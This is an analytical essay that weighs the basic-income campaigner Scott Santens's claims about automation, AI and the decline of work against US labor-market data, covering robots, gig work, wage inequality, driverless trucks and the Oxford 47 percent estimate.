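# Scott Santens on automation, AI and the decline of work

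## What does Scott Santens claim about automation and jobs?

Scott Santens is an American writer who campaigns for an unconditional basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every individual with no work requirement or means test. In his version, the payment is large enough to keep the recipient above the poverty line. He came to the idea in 2013 through an interest in robots, and automation has remained central to his case. According to *Scott Santens*, a short profile by Munk Debates, he has lived since 2016 with a basic income that he crowdfunded. The profile also notes that Andrew Yang, who ran for US president in 2020 on a promise of UBI, acknowledged Santens in a book as an influence.

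Santens starts from the problem of technological unemployment, the loss of paid work to machines. Critics of this fear call it the Luddite fallacy, after the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. They argue that pessimists have predicted the end of work for two centuries and have been wrong every time, because new kinds of jobs replaced the old ones. Santens mostly grants that new jobs have kept appearing, but he denies that they are as good as the jobs they replaced and doubts that there will always be enough of them. He tends to make these two separate claims together, which is much of the reason his argument is hard to judge.

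### How automation makes work worse

Santens gives the fullest version of the argument in a speech he wrote for an audience in Sweden in late 2017, published as *It's Time for Technology to Serve All Humankind with Universal Basic Income*. It begins with the social rule that people need money for food and shelter, and most can get it only by working. Under that rule, a machine that lowers the demand for someone's labor threatens their access to food and shelter as well as their job.

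Santens says employers first automate jobs where the savings are large and the technology can already do the work. These are middle-skill jobs, such as those of assembly-line workers and office clerks. Replacing badly paid workers saves little, and although replacing highly skilled workers would save a lot, machines aren't good enough yet. Middle-skill jobs therefore shrink relative to low-skill and high-skill ones, which economists call job polarization. Santens expects automation to spread to lower-skill jobs as machines get cheaper and to higher-skill jobs as they get more capable.

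Santens thinks some displaced clerks move up into skilled work, but most take whatever jobs they can find because they still have rent to pay. They compete for those jobs with everyone else who has just lost similar work. In his account, wages fall, full-time jobs become part-time, employees become contractors, and paydays become unpredictable. He argues that recessions speed this up because firms under pressure discover which workers they can do without. His favorite example is the US oil industry, where many workers did not return when the rigs restarted after a slump.

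Once people will work for very little, machines become a poorer investment and employers put off buying them. Meanwhile, workers have moved from jobs where they produced a lot per hour to jobs where they produce less. Santens concludes that automation can slow productivity growth. He needs an argument like this because a skeptic would expect rapid automation to cause a surge in output per hour. The argument is ingenious but also convenient, since it makes his account consistent with either a slowdown or a surge. It also has the awkward implication that higher wages should speed up automation, which he accepts. At a Washington panel in October 2015, transcribed in Brookings' *How Robotics Will Affect the Availability of Employment and Social Benefits* (2015), he said that a higher minimum wage would make firms automate faster and that this might be a good thing.

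### Joblessness that nobody counts

Santens stretches the term "technological unemployment" to include people who must find work and do find it. "Technological unemployment is so much more than actual unemployment," he writes in *Cutting the Gordian Knot of Technological Unemployment with Unconditional Basic Income*, a version of his chapter for the book *Surviving the Machine Age*. He retells the story of the boy who cried wolf so that the boy is right, the wolf is already eating the sheep, and the villagers have trained themselves not to see it.

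Santens argues that the unemployment people expect from automation is hidden in the employment figures. Part of it takes the form of unnecessary jobs, which the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs" in a 2013 essay. Another part is the growth of alternative work, meaning temporary, on-call, contract and freelance work without the benefits of standard employment. Santens also describes what he calls taskification, in which software lets a firm split a job into small tasks and pay for each separately, so a worker may have income one hour and none the next. He counts this as technological *under*employment. He argues that as long as a society requires people to have jobs to survive, they will find or invent them, and the mass joblessness people fear will never appear in the statistics.

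Santens's claim about job quality, in its most developed form, is that displaced people find new work, but most of it is less secure and worse paid. He had put it more simply in August 2015, in *Everything You Think You Know About The History and Future of Jobs*, where he described "an eroding middle, a relatively slowing top, and a vastly growing bottom." In a 2017 article, *The Real Story of Automation Beginning with One Simple Chart*, he wrote that "the only honest debate to be had is over the nature of re-employment."

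Santens claims just as often that automation leaves fewer people in paid work overall. In an early essay, *Why Should We Support the Idea of an Unconditional Basic Income?*, he describes Americans as "automating away half our jobs in the next 20 years." On the Brookings panel he told the audience that "we're looking at a future without jobs," a few minutes after warning them never to underestimate people's ability to invent jobs when they have to. He distinguishes jobs, which people do for income, from work, which they do because it means something to them, and he expects work to continue. Even in the 2017 sentence about re-employment, he also says the evidence shows that the employed share of the population is shrinking.

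The two claims are in tension. If displaced people take useless work because they need income, employment should fall less. Yet in the 2017 article Santens forecasts that the next recession will put more than ten million Americans out of work. Both claims could hold if finding new work takes time, many people are between bad jobs when a recession hits, and some give up looking. Santens does say that spells of unemployment are getting longer, but he doesn't say how much displacement ends in bad jobs and how much in none. In the August 2015 article he left the question open, since "either way, consumer buying power is likely to steeply erode." That may be enough for a basic income campaign, but the split between bad jobs and no jobs is the most important number in a labor market forecast, and he doesn't give it.

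### Could anything prove him wrong?

A theory that expects hidden joblessness is open to the objection that high unemployment would confirm it, while low unemployment, on the widened definition, would not count against it. The objection has some force in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Deadline for Basic Income* (2026), from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international association for the study and discussion of basic income, put US unemployment at 4.3 percent in May and conceded that anyone who sees mass unemployment from AI already is overstating the evidence. It also suggested that the harm may first appear as fewer entry-level jobs, slower hiring, shorter hours and pressure on wages, which an unfriendly reader could see as changing the prediction to fit the evidence.

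Santens could reasonably reply that his account is testable. It would be wrong if most displaced workers moved into better-paid and steadier jobs, or if the employed share of the population kept rising as automation continued. In 2017 he listed the signs to look for: a falling employment rate, more low-skill jobs, more temporary and gig work, monthly incomes that vary more, worse benefits, and longer job searches. Statisticians can measure all of these. He also predicted that the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job would drop from 79 percent to 69 percent or lower in the next recession.

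The reply is incomplete, however. Santens cites polls in which some 87 percent of the world's workers say they do not feel engaged by their jobs, but surveys don't measure whether a job needs to exist, and a bored nurse is still doing necessary work.

On the Brookings panel, Nick Hanauer, a Seattle venture capitalist who campaigned for a higher minimum wage, argued that a Starbucks barista is as well trained as the autoworker who earned a middle-class income in the 1950s or 1960s, and works for an equally profitable company, but lacks power. If Hanauer is right, every indicator on Santens's list could get worse with automation playing only a small part. Santens has partly conceded this. In *Introducing the Income To Support All Foundation*, the 2023 announcement of his nonprofit, he blamed low wages on lower taxes, weaker unions and offshoring as well as on automation. Improvement in the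 indicators could therefore refute him, but to be proved right by their decline, he would also have to show that machines caused it.

### From "Manna" to ChatGPT

Santens dates his interest to a post that reached Reddit's front page in late 2013, about how badly people underestimate the speed of technical change. In *Reddit, Robots, and Resources*, he recalled being struck by the robotic trucks in Rio Tinto's mines. He went on to read "Manna," a story by Marshall Brain, the founder of HowStuffWorks, about a program that manages a fast-food restaurant's staff by giving them step-by-step instructions. The program first replaces the manager. Once it has reduced every job to simple instructions, machines can follow them too, and the rest of the staff lose their jobs. In one of Brain's two futures, the state locks the unemployed away in giant housing blocks; in the other, set in Australia, everyone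 shares in what the machines produce.

Many of Santens's ideas already appear in *Manna*. Taskification is close to what the story's software does to the restaurant staff. Santens also kept the story's idea of two possible futures. In *ChatGPT Has Already Decreased My Income Security, and Likely Yours Too* (February 2023), he wrote that since 2013 he had expected mass displacement in the mid-2020s, and that he had never thought the status quo was an option.

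Santens's first writings emphasized job loss. He published "Machine Labor Day" on Medium on 1 September 2014 in response to fast-food workers who were campaigning for $15 an hour. He told them that a higher minimum wage would hasten their replacement by tablets and burger machines, that humans could become "this century's horses," and that hardware and software might take over half of all jobs within twenty years. A secondary theme is the gig economy and its "precariat," the economist Guy Standing's word for people who live from one insecure job to the next. Josh Martin, summarizing the essay for BIEN, took its subject to be a coming influx of unemployed low-skill workers.

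The August 2015 article complicated that picture by drawing on a chart of US employment by the MIT economist David Autor, which showed the least skilled jobs growing decade after decade while middle-skilled jobs declined. Santens observed that this was the reverse of what one would expect if the simplest jobs were the easiest to automate. His 2017 account explains the pattern by considering pay as well as simplicity, and it moves the burger machine from the beginning of the process to a later stage. He kept his larger forecast. The August 2015 article opens with a well-known Oxford estimate that 47 percent of existing jobs could be automated within two decades, and his pieces on self-driving trucks (2015) and deep learning (2016) argued that large losses were still to come.

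In the 2017 speech, Santens described the decline of work as already under way instead of predicting it. He asked his listeners to guess the year when new jobs would be mostly worse than the old ones and a shrinking share of people would have work at all, then said that for the United States it was "right around 1990." By his reading, that was when routine jobs stopped growing in number and working hours began to lengthen again. Giving a past date was useful to both Santens and his critics because the claim could already be checked.

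After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Santens first responded by discussing its effect on his own income. He reasoned that people who ask a chatbot about basic income don't visit his blog, so they don't become patrons. He guessed that he might so far have lost one supporter, worth two dollars a month. The loss was trivial, but he already felt less sure of his future income, and he considered that uncertainty a harm in itself. He founded the Income To Support All Foundation in March 2023.

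That year he also wrote his most careful treatment of the question, *A.I. Will Not Displace Everyone, Everywhere, All at Once*. In it he imagines a call center with 100 staff. If AI cuts the average wait from thirty minutes to three, everybody keeps their job and the firm may win enough customers to hire more. If it cuts the wait from ten minutes to nothing, people sit idle, and the firm may let fifty of them go unless it gains new customers. Santens now treats job loss as dependent on demand. "There is no 'end of work,'" he writes, and he expects AI to hurt the upper middle of the labor market more than the lower middle. Although he wrote the article to calm people down, he also thinks it possible that 120 million Americans will have jobs instead of 165 million, a fall of more than a quarter.

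From his Reddit days to the automation tax he proposed in September 2026, Santens has held that machines reduce the labor a society needs, and that this is a misfortune only because most people have no claim on income except through a job. The harm he points to first has changed. In *AI, Automation, and the Urgent Case for Universal Basic Income*, a 2025 interview with Nick Wentz for the newsletter Forward Future, he still expected AI to displace people soon, but he asked readers not to watch only the unemployment rate: "Look for increases in inequality and continued wage stagnation." By then his measure was pay, and he dated the turning point to 1973, when American pay stopped keeping up with productivity. He gives different dates when he has other measures in mind.

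In a January 2026 essay, Santens (2026) predicted more churn and restructuring, and more jobs that exist on paper but pay less and offer fewer benefits. He also described how AI could make workers poorer without taking their jobs. "The threat of replacement is enough to weaken bargaining power," he wrote, because once an employer can credibly claim to need fewer people, those who stay lose the leverage to ask for more. Job counts would not capture this loss.

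## Does the US job market since 1980 bear him out?

Almost all of Santens's evidence is American and most of it stops in 2017 or earlier, so it can now be checked against most of a decade of later data. His description of the past is more accurate than the forecasts he based on it. He also tends to blame machines more than the economists he cites do.

### The eroding middle

In August 2015, Santens relied on a chart from Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). It ranks 318 occupations by their 1979 pay, as a proxy for skill, and shows how the share of total employment in each part of the ranking changed over four periods up to 2012. Low-paid manual jobs gained share faster in each successive period. Losses in the middle spread to higher-paid jobs, reaching about the 45th percentile of the ranking in the 1980s and passing the 75th after 1999. Sales, office, production and machine-operating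 jobs together fell from 60 percent of employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012.

Santens (2015), in *Everything You Think You Know About The History and Future of Jobs*, reports these findings correctly but then claims that low-skill jobs have been steeply replacing both middle-skill and high-skill ones since the 1970s. Autor found that pattern only from about 2000. Before then, high-skill jobs were gaining too, and from 1980 to 2010 professional, technical and managerial jobs grew faster than in the previous four decades. The chart also plots shares of employment, so an occupation can fall on it while still adding workers.

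Santens mentions that he and Autor reach different conclusions, but doesn't explain why. Autor's reason is that when a machine takes over some of the tasks in a job, the remaining tasks often become more valuable. Cash machines cut the number of tellers per bank branch by more than a third between 1988 and 2004. They also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose slightly between 1980 and 2010. Autor expected polarization to fade because many middle-skill jobs, such as those of plumbers and radiology technicians, mix routine tasks with judgment and personal contact. He doubted that employers could split off the routine tasks, a process Santens calls taskification, without a serious loss of quality.

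Autor supports Santens on one important point. After 2000, pay in low-wage service jobs fell while the number of those jobs grew quickly, and Autor's "strong hunch" was that people squeezed out of middle-skill work had crowded into them. But in the 1990s, when employers were short of workers, pay in the same kinds of jobs rose. So whether displaced middle-skill workers lower everybody's wages depends a good deal on how tight the labor market is.

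The labor market tightened again in the late 2010s. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, found that polarization stopped around 2016. Over the next six years, the shares of employment in low-paid and middle-paid occupations each fell by about 2 percentage points, while the share in high-paid occupations rose by a little over 4. Service jobs lost nearly all their growth from the 2000s, except in health support. Middle-paid work was still declining, as Santens said it would, but the low-paid work he called the "vastly growing bottom" had begun to shrink too.

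Santens could reply that he expected machines to reach low-paid work once that work became expensive enough to be worth automating. Deming and colleagues think rising wages were the more immediate reason that service jobs stalled, but they accept that higher labor costs could encourage things like self-service checkouts. They also found that retail sales lost 850,000 jobs between 2013 and 2023, probably because of online shopping, while the economy as a whole added more than 19 million. The growth went to well-paid occupations, which doesn't fit his account. However, occupational shares don't show what happened to individual workers. Few of the shop assistants who lost their jobs will have become software developers, and some may have fared exactly as he says.

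His date for the turning point, around 1990, is harder to defend. Deming and colleagues measured what they call churn by adding up how much each occupation's share of employment rose or fell over a decade. Churn was lowest from 1990 to 2017, in data going back to 1880, and highest from 1940 to 1970, a period people now remember for its good jobs. Churn does not capture worse hours or benefits within an occupation, so it can't show whether job quality declined. But if automation displaced people on a new scale after 1990, it did so without shifting employment between occupations any faster than before.

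### Rigs, recessions and the forecast for 2020

The oil-rig chart plots the number of US drilling rigs against employment in the oil industry. Both fell when the price of oil dropped from about $100 a barrel to under $30. The number of rigs began to recover in 2016, but employment did not. Santens points to "iron roughnecks," machines that connect lengths of drill pipe, and to an expectation that a crew of 20 would soon shrink to 5.

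The rebound on the chart is too short to distinguish workers who would never return from those companies had not yet rehired. Firms that have just survived a price crash have good reason to delay hiring, and oilfield hiring did pick up in 2017 and 2018, though not to its earlier peak. The number of rigs is also a poor guide to how much work there is. Companies were drilling longer wells, drilling several from one site, and leaving some unfinished until prices improved, which delayed the labor-intensive fracking stage. Santens himself offers an explanation that doesn't involve automation, which is that oil companies had been employing more people than they needed when oil was $100 a barrel. He starts with an estimate that up to 220,000 of the 440,000 jobs lost worldwide might never come back, but by the end of the article he describes hundreds of thousands of jobs as "just lost due to oil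 rig automation."

Respectable research supports his broader claim that every downturn permanently squeezes out labor. Siu and Jaimovich (2019) link the loss of middle-skill jobs to how easily machines can take over work that follows a set procedure. They had earlier found that these jobs disappear mostly during recessions and don't return, which would explain why employment was so slow to recover after the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2008–09. But other rich countries were automating the same kinds of work. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2017) examined 71 recessions in 17 countries and found that employment had not been recovering more slowly in recent decades, even in the industries that used the most routine labor or robots. The slow US recoveries therefore probably had a cause more particular to the United States.

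Santens had forecast more than ten million people out of work and an employment rate of 69 percent or lower among people aged 25 to 54. His own test came sooner than expected. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the rate for that age group fell from above 80 percent in February 2020 to just under 70 percent in April. Employers cut more than 20 million jobs in two months.

The numbers are remarkably close, but the forecast about automation failed. The cause was a pandemic that closed restaurants, hotels and shops, and the jobs came back. Santens had predicted that the economy would turn out not to need these workers. Instead, employers hired again so fast that they complained of shortages. Total employment passed its pre-pandemic level in 2022. After the 2008 crisis, the same recovery had taken more than six years. The prime-age employment rate reached almost 81 percent in 2023 and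 2024, its highest in more than two decades, and stayed above 80 percent through 2025.

His claim that the US reached "peak labor" in 2000 is true in a narrow sense. The prime-age employment rate peaked that year at nearly 82 percent and has not quite returned to that level, but the country has about 25 million more jobs than it had then. The employment rate among all adults has fallen further since 2000, largely because the population is older and more people have retired. In 2015 Santens made the decline look worse by quoting 62.6 percent as the share of people with jobs, at "a record 38-year low." That figure was the participation rate, which also counts unemployed people looking for work.

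These totals combine different trends for men and women. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Inequality in the US* (2023) shows that the gap between men's and women's employment rates at ages 25 to 60 shrank from 30 percentage points in the mid-1970s to about 10 in 2022. It shrank partly because more women took jobs and partly because men's employment underwent a long decline. The men's decline is better evidence for Santens than the 2000 peak, although it began well before industrial robots were common.

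### What robots did to employment

The strongest study Santens cites for outright job loss is by Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, and calculated how exposed each was to industrial robots. For each of 19 industries, they multiplied the national increase in robots per 1,000 workers by that industry's share of local employment, then added up the results. Detroit scores very high because of its car plants. American firms might have bought robots in response to their own troubles, so the economists used the spread of robots in the same industries in other rich countries to isolate the effect of better technology.

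Areas more exposed to robots lost more jobs between 1990 and 2007. In *Robots and jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) estimated that one extra robot per 1,000 workers lowered the local employment rate by 0.37 percentage points relative to other areas. The national effect was smaller because cheaper goods from automated factories help businesses elsewhere, and allowing for this trade reduced the estimate to 0.34 points. It fell to 0.18 points when they also accounted for local shops and services that lost business as factory workers lost pay. Imports from China and Mexico, offshoring and spending on computers did not account for the result, and the exposed areas had not followed different trends before 1990.

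Santens quotes only the 0.34 figure. He then says that robots are expected to quadruple by 2025, to 7 per 1,000 workers, which would mean the loss of up to 3.4 million jobs. The United States had about 1.8 robots per 1,000 workers in 2017, so this means adding 5.2, which at 0.34 points each would lower the employment rate by nearly 1.8 points. Acemoglu and Restrepo had done this calculation themselves and got a range of 0.94 to 1.76 points. Santens uses the top of that range and doesn't mention that the Boston Consulting Group called the scenario behind it "aggressive."

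Both inputs now look too high. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the published version of the study, puts the effect at 0.2 points per extra robot. The world's stock of robots did grow quickly, but much of the growth was in China. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 380,000 industrial robots in the United States in 2023, or roughly 2.4 per 1,000 workers.

| Calculation | Extra robots per 1,000 workers | Effect of each, in points | Fall in employment rate |
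|---|---|---|---|
| Santens's forecast for 2025 | 5.2 | 0.34 | about 1.8 points |
| The same robots, with the 2020 estimate | 5.2 | 0.20 | about 1.0 point |
| Actual robots by 2023, with the 2020 estimate | 0.6 | 0.20 | about 0.1 point |

Santens's own conversion from points to jobs puts the last row at a little over 200,000 jobs, compared with his forecast of 3.4 million. The estimate is based on robots from 1990 to 2007 and might not apply to newer ones, but it would have to be too low by a factor of about fifteen for his forecast to be right.

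Santens also wrote that the losses from all technology combined would "undoubtedly" be larger. That doesn't follow, because some inventions create work. Deming and colleagues describe later research by Autor that separates patents that replace workers from those that make workers more productive, and employment grows where the second kind is common. In MIT News' *How many jobs do robots really replace?*, Acemoglu called automation "a real force to be grappled with" but said his results didn't support the view that robots will take every job.

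For manufacturing as a whole, Santens relies on a 2015 study from Ball State University. In his 2017 speech, he concluded from it that only 13 percent of factory job losses had a cause other than greater efficiency. The study calculated that producing 2010's output at 2000's productivity would have required 20.9 million workers instead of 12.1 million. The difference is 8.8 million, yet manufacturing lost fewer than 6 million jobs in that decade. The figure therefore measures how much productivity rose, not how many people machines replaced. Productivity can also rise because imports drive the least efficient factories out of business. The economist Susan Houseman has shown, too, that much of the measured growth in factory output came from the computer industry, where statisticians count a faster chip as more production.

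Trade deserves much more than 13 percent of the blame. Acemoglu, Autor and three colleagues estimated that competition from Chinese imports eliminated 2 million to 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011. MIT Sloan puts the losses in the robots study at about 400,000 jobs. Acemoglu worked on both studies, so a split between rival camps of economists can't explain the difference. Industrial robots are only one kind of automation, and Santens is right that modern offshoring depends on information technology, as Autor also says. But moving a factory to Shenzhen for cheaper labor is a poor example of automation.

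### Nine million precarious jobs

In the same speech, Santens said that all 9 million net new American jobs this century were alternative work rather than standard employment. His source was a survey by Lawrence Katz of Harvard and Alan Krueger of Princeton. The government had stopped asking about such work after 2005, so in late 2015 Katz and Krueger put similar questions to an online panel. They found that the share of workers in alternative arrangements had risen from under 11 percent to nearly 16 percent in ten years, enough to account for all the net growth in employment. Santens wrongly applied this finding to the whole century so far, but his claim otherwise reflected the best evidence then available.

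That finding did not hold up after the Bureau of Labor Statistics revived its survey in May 2017. The results, published a year later, put the share at about 10 percent, slightly lower than in 2005. Katz and Krueger reexamined their data and concluded in 2019 that the real increase was probably only one or two percentage points. Some people had taken such work because the job market was still weak in 2015, and the online panel had probably exaggerated the rest. The Bureau repeated its survey in July 2023 and again found about one worker in ten. If that share holds steady while employment grows, about nine in ten net new jobs are standard ones.

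The official survey asks about people's main job, so it misses an office worker who drives for Uber at weekends. It also treats a cashier whose shifts change every week as a standard employee. Santens worries about such insecurity, citing a figure that 74 percent of workers in the bottom fifth see their incomes vary by 30 percent from month to month. That is a hardship, but a single figure can't establish that it is getting worse or that machines are the reason. The general move from employee to contractor that he described in 2017 has not happened.

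### Where the money went

In the 2025 interview with Wentz, Santens used pay as his main measure of the harm. He cited research from RAND, a policy research organization, to put the loss at $79 trillion that would otherwise have gone to the bottom 90 percent.

RAND researchers took incomes at each level in 1975, projected them forward at the economy's growth rate, and compared the result with what people actually received. *A New Approach to Measuring Income Inequality Over Recent Decades* gives the figures for full-time workers aged 25 to 54, in 2018 dollars. The median worker's income rose from $42,000 to $50,000, but would have reached $92,000 if it had kept pace with the economy. The average for the top 1 percent rose from $289,000 to almost $1.4 million, more than twice what it would have been at the economy's growth rate. Price (2025), in *Measuring the Income Gap from 1975 to 2023*,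 extended the work and put the shortfall for the bottom 90 percent at $3.9 trillion for 2023 alone and $79 trillion since 1975. The earlier total was about $50 trillion, and inflation and the extra years account for part of the increase.

Economists disagree about how much inequality has grown. Equitable Growth's *New research doesn’t overturn consensus on rising U.S. income inequality* defends the usual view against Gerald Auten and David Splinter, who find a much smaller rise. RAND counts taxable income, which leaves out employer health insurance and many government benefits. Even so, few economists doubt that typical pay has grown more slowly than output per hour.

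The RAND figure is the result of a subtraction, so it doesn't separate the effect of automation from that of tax cuts or weaker unions. In 2025 Santens offered it as a measure of what automation had done. A year later, in *Universal Basic Income Is Your Productivity Dividend*, he attributed the same $79 trillion to "deliberate policy choices." He wrote that a lower minimum wage, weaker unions, tax cuts for the rich and deregulation had broken the link between productivity and pay, and did not list automation among the causes.

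The labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, has fallen too. On the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure for businesses outside farming, it fell from more than 60 percent in 2000 to below 54 percent in late 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Economists have blamed automation, Chinese competition, the market power of large companies and the decline of unions. Gene Grossman and Ezra Oberfield reviewed this research in 2022 and observed that the effects estimated in the papers add up to many times the actual decline. At least some of the estimates must be far too large, and nobody has shown convincingly which ones.

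Acemoglu and Restrepo give Santens his strongest support on wages. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), they attribute between 50 and 70 percent of the change in the US wage structure from 1980 to 2016 to the falling relative pay of groups who did routine work in industries that automated quickly. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, argued in 2013 that changes in the mix of occupations do not drive wage inequality at all. This is awkward for Santens because his 2026 essay takes its comparison of productivity and pay from the same institute.

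Even if Acemoglu and Restrepo are right, their percentage can't be applied to the $79 trillion. They were explaining why some groups of workers, sorted by education, age, sex and so on, fell behind others. Much of the RAND gap comes from incomes at the very top pulling away from everyone else's, including those of other highly educated people, which has little to do with routine work.

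## Does AI threaten the jobs that earlier automation spared?

Industrial robots and office software mostly took over work that someone could reduce to instructions, and a great deal of other work was left to people. In his 2016 essay *Deep Learning Is Going to Teach Us All the Lesson*, Santens argued that AI would soon threaten that work too. He wrote it after AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Se-dol at the board game Go by four games to one.

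### Four kinds of work

The essay classifies work as cognitive or manual, depending on whether it mainly uses the brain or the body, and as routine or nonroutine, depending on whether it varies from day to day. A filing clerk does routine cognitive work, an assembly-line worker routine manual work, a manager nonroutine cognitive work, and a cleaner nonroutine manual work. In 2003, Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used much the same division to explain which jobs computers replace. Routine work, for which programmers can write rules, stopped growing around 1990, according to Santens, while nonroutine jobs kept increasing.

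Santens compares the economy to a plane with four engines that can still fly on two. Deep learning threatens the remaining two, the jobs that earlier automation spared, because it doesn't need people to write the rules. Nobody can write instructions that pick out every chair and nothing else, but a program can learn to recognize chairs from millions of labeled pictures. AlphaGo learned from human games and from playing itself, and it won perhaps ten years earlier than experts had expected. Santens concludes that no human job is "uniquely safe anymore." In the past, displaced workers could move into work that machines couldn't do. If machines can learn the new work as well, he argues, new jobs for people may not appear.

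That is right, but "need not" is a weaker claim than "will not." A machine that can learn a job in principle may still cost more than a person, or take twenty years to become reliable. Santens tended to treat the timing as unimportant. He wrote that the new answer to questions about what machines would do next was "any time now."

Truck driving is a good test of how much the date matters. Autor, Levy and Murnane had given it as an example of nonroutine manual work that computers were unlikely to take over, and Santens had already made a detailed forecast about it.

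### The truck forecast

In *Self-Driving Trucks Are Going to Hit Us Like a Human-Driven Truck*, from 2015, Santens cited a trade association's figure of 3.5 million professional truck drivers in the United States. Another 5.2 million people worked in the industry without driving, for a total of 8.7 million trucking jobs. Roadside restaurants and motels also depend on truckers, and the people who work there spend their wages in the same small towns. He estimated that well over 10 million workers relied at least partly on truckers' incomes. Trucking paid about $40,000 a year and was, in his view, almost the last middle-class job open to people without a degree.

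Santens used Glenrio, Texas, to illustrate what would follow from driverless trucks. It became a ghost town after an interstate highway bypassed Route 66. In the 1950s and later, bypassed businesses could at least move to the new road, but with driverless trucks they would have nowhere to move.

Santens thought self-driving trucks were close. Daimler had just put a truck on the road in Nevada that could steer itself on the highway with a driver in the seat. Trucks had to handle only highways, which are simpler than city streets, and firms could begin with convoys in which a driverless truck followed one with a driver. He wrote that the only real barrier was "purely legal in nature, not technical or economic." After comparing several forecasts, he expected massive disruption to start between 2020 and 2030, and he ended by imagining roads full of self-driving vehicles within a decade.

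The law was not the main obstacle. Texas legalized vehicles without a human driver in 2017, yet Aurora, a Pittsburgh company, didn't start hauling freight there without one until 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the cab because the truck's manufacturer asked for one. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) lists ten driverless trucks that December, a number the company then reduced while it prepared new hardware. By June 2026 its trucks had covered 440,000 miles, according to Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026). Four or five long-haul drivers cover about that distance in a year.

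However, some trucks now run on Texas roads with no backup driver, as Mogg (2026) reports in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*. Aurora's network also reaches Phoenix, about 1,000 miles from Fort Worth, and this route shows why Santens expected companies to want the technology. Federal rules make a driver rest for ten hours after at most eleven hours of driving, and Aurora (2026) claims that a truck without a driver can cut the journey time nearly in half.

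In February, Aurora expected to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026), and the freight carrier Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 vehicles that use Aurora's system. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that Aurora's competitor Kodiak still had a safety observer on its Dallas–Houston trucks in September and hoped to remove that person by the end of the year. The law still matters in California, where the state issued its first testing permits in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to overturn the rules that allow them, according to Popa (2026) in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*.

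Meanwhile, the number of drivers has grown, so the roadside towns have not lost their customers. The United States had 1.6 million heavy-truck drivers in 2010, including the self-employed, according to an archived edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*. The current edition lists 2.2 million in 2024 and projects 4 percent more by 2034. Median pay rose somewhat faster than inflation, from $40,260 in the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2015* to $57,440 in May 2024.

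Santens had also exaggerated how many people were in danger. Figures in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Employment in Select Freight Transportation-Related Occupations* (2016) add up to 2.8 million employed truck drivers in 2014, of whom only 1.6 million drove heavy trucks. Most of the others made deliveries, often on city streets, where he agreed driving was harder to automate. The count leaves out self-employed drivers, so his total of 3.5 million may not be far off, but a forecast about highways should not have included all of them. And many of the 5.2 million people who didn't drive would still have been needed to load, repair and dispatch trucks.

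Steve Viscelli, a University of Pennsylvania sociologist who studies trucking, gave a much smaller estimate in a 2018 report quoted in FreightWaves' *Driverless days ahead*. He identified about 294,000 long-distance drivers with few specialized tasks as most at risk. In Penn Today's *Science fiction or the future of trucking?*, he predicted "a couple hundred thousand jobs lost" and many new ones created. Driverless trucks would cover the highway between depots on the edges of cities, and people would drive the trailers from there. Many drivers also load, stock shelves and do paperwork, so a company that automates the driving may still need people for the other work.

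Viscelli is less reassuring about the quality of the new jobs. Long-haul work is hard, but it pays better than most driving, and the local jobs that replace it might not. Viscelli (2020) also describes an alternative in which the driver stays in the cab while the truck drives itself, and the employer avoids paying for those hours. In the 1970s, truckers earned the equivalent of more than $100,000 a year, about twice what drivers at the companies most likely to automate were earning in 2020. Viscelli attributes the decline to deregulation and the loss of union power, and adds that satellite tracking helped managers push drivers harder. Santens would expect good jobs to turn into bad ones, but this happened to truckers decades before any truck could drive itself.

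The disruption could still start within the period he predicted, which ends in 2030. A few hundred trucks could become many thousands by then, since Aurora's supplier plans to increase production to 1,000 vehicles next year. But eleven years after he forecast imminent ruin for millions of people, there should be some effect on employment, and so far no one can detect any.

### Half of all jobs, and 250 million people

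Santens supported the deep-learning essay with the Oxford estimate he had cited in 2015, now rounded up to "about half of all existing jobs by 2033." Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who published the estimate in 2013, had estimated only how many people worked in occupations that computers could potentially take over. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged whether computers could in principle take over each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on those judgments, using nine traits such as how much dexterity, originality or persuasion an occupation requires, and applied it to 702 occupations. About 47 percent of American workers were in occupations that scored above 0.7, which they called high risk. They guessed that the technology might arrive in "perhaps a decade or two" and did not estimate how many jobs employers would cut.

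The result depends heavily on treating all jobs in an occupation as alike. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used survey data on what individual workers do and estimated that only 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk. People with the same job title do different things, and many of them spend part of the day on tasks that machines do badly. Santens also cites a White House report that gave workers earning under $20 an hour an 83 percent chance of losing their jobs to machines. The White House economists based that figure on Frey and Osborne's scores, so the essay presents one estimate as if it were two.

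Frey and Osborne have since stressed that they were estimating exposure to automation, not predicting unemployment. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, written after ChatGPT's release, they accepted that AI had overcome some of the obstacles to automation they had counted on, particularly in creative work and remote dealings with people. They expected face-to-face work to hold its value. Frey has compared generative AI to Uber, which let people without a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets compete for fares. Taxi drivers earned less, but more people worked as drivers. This outcome is closer to what Santens says about worse jobs than to his use of the 47 percent figure.

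The essay also cites a World Economic Forum forecast that 15 large economies would lose a net 5 million jobs by 2020. But the United States alone added about 9 million jobs between the start of 2016 and the pandemic.

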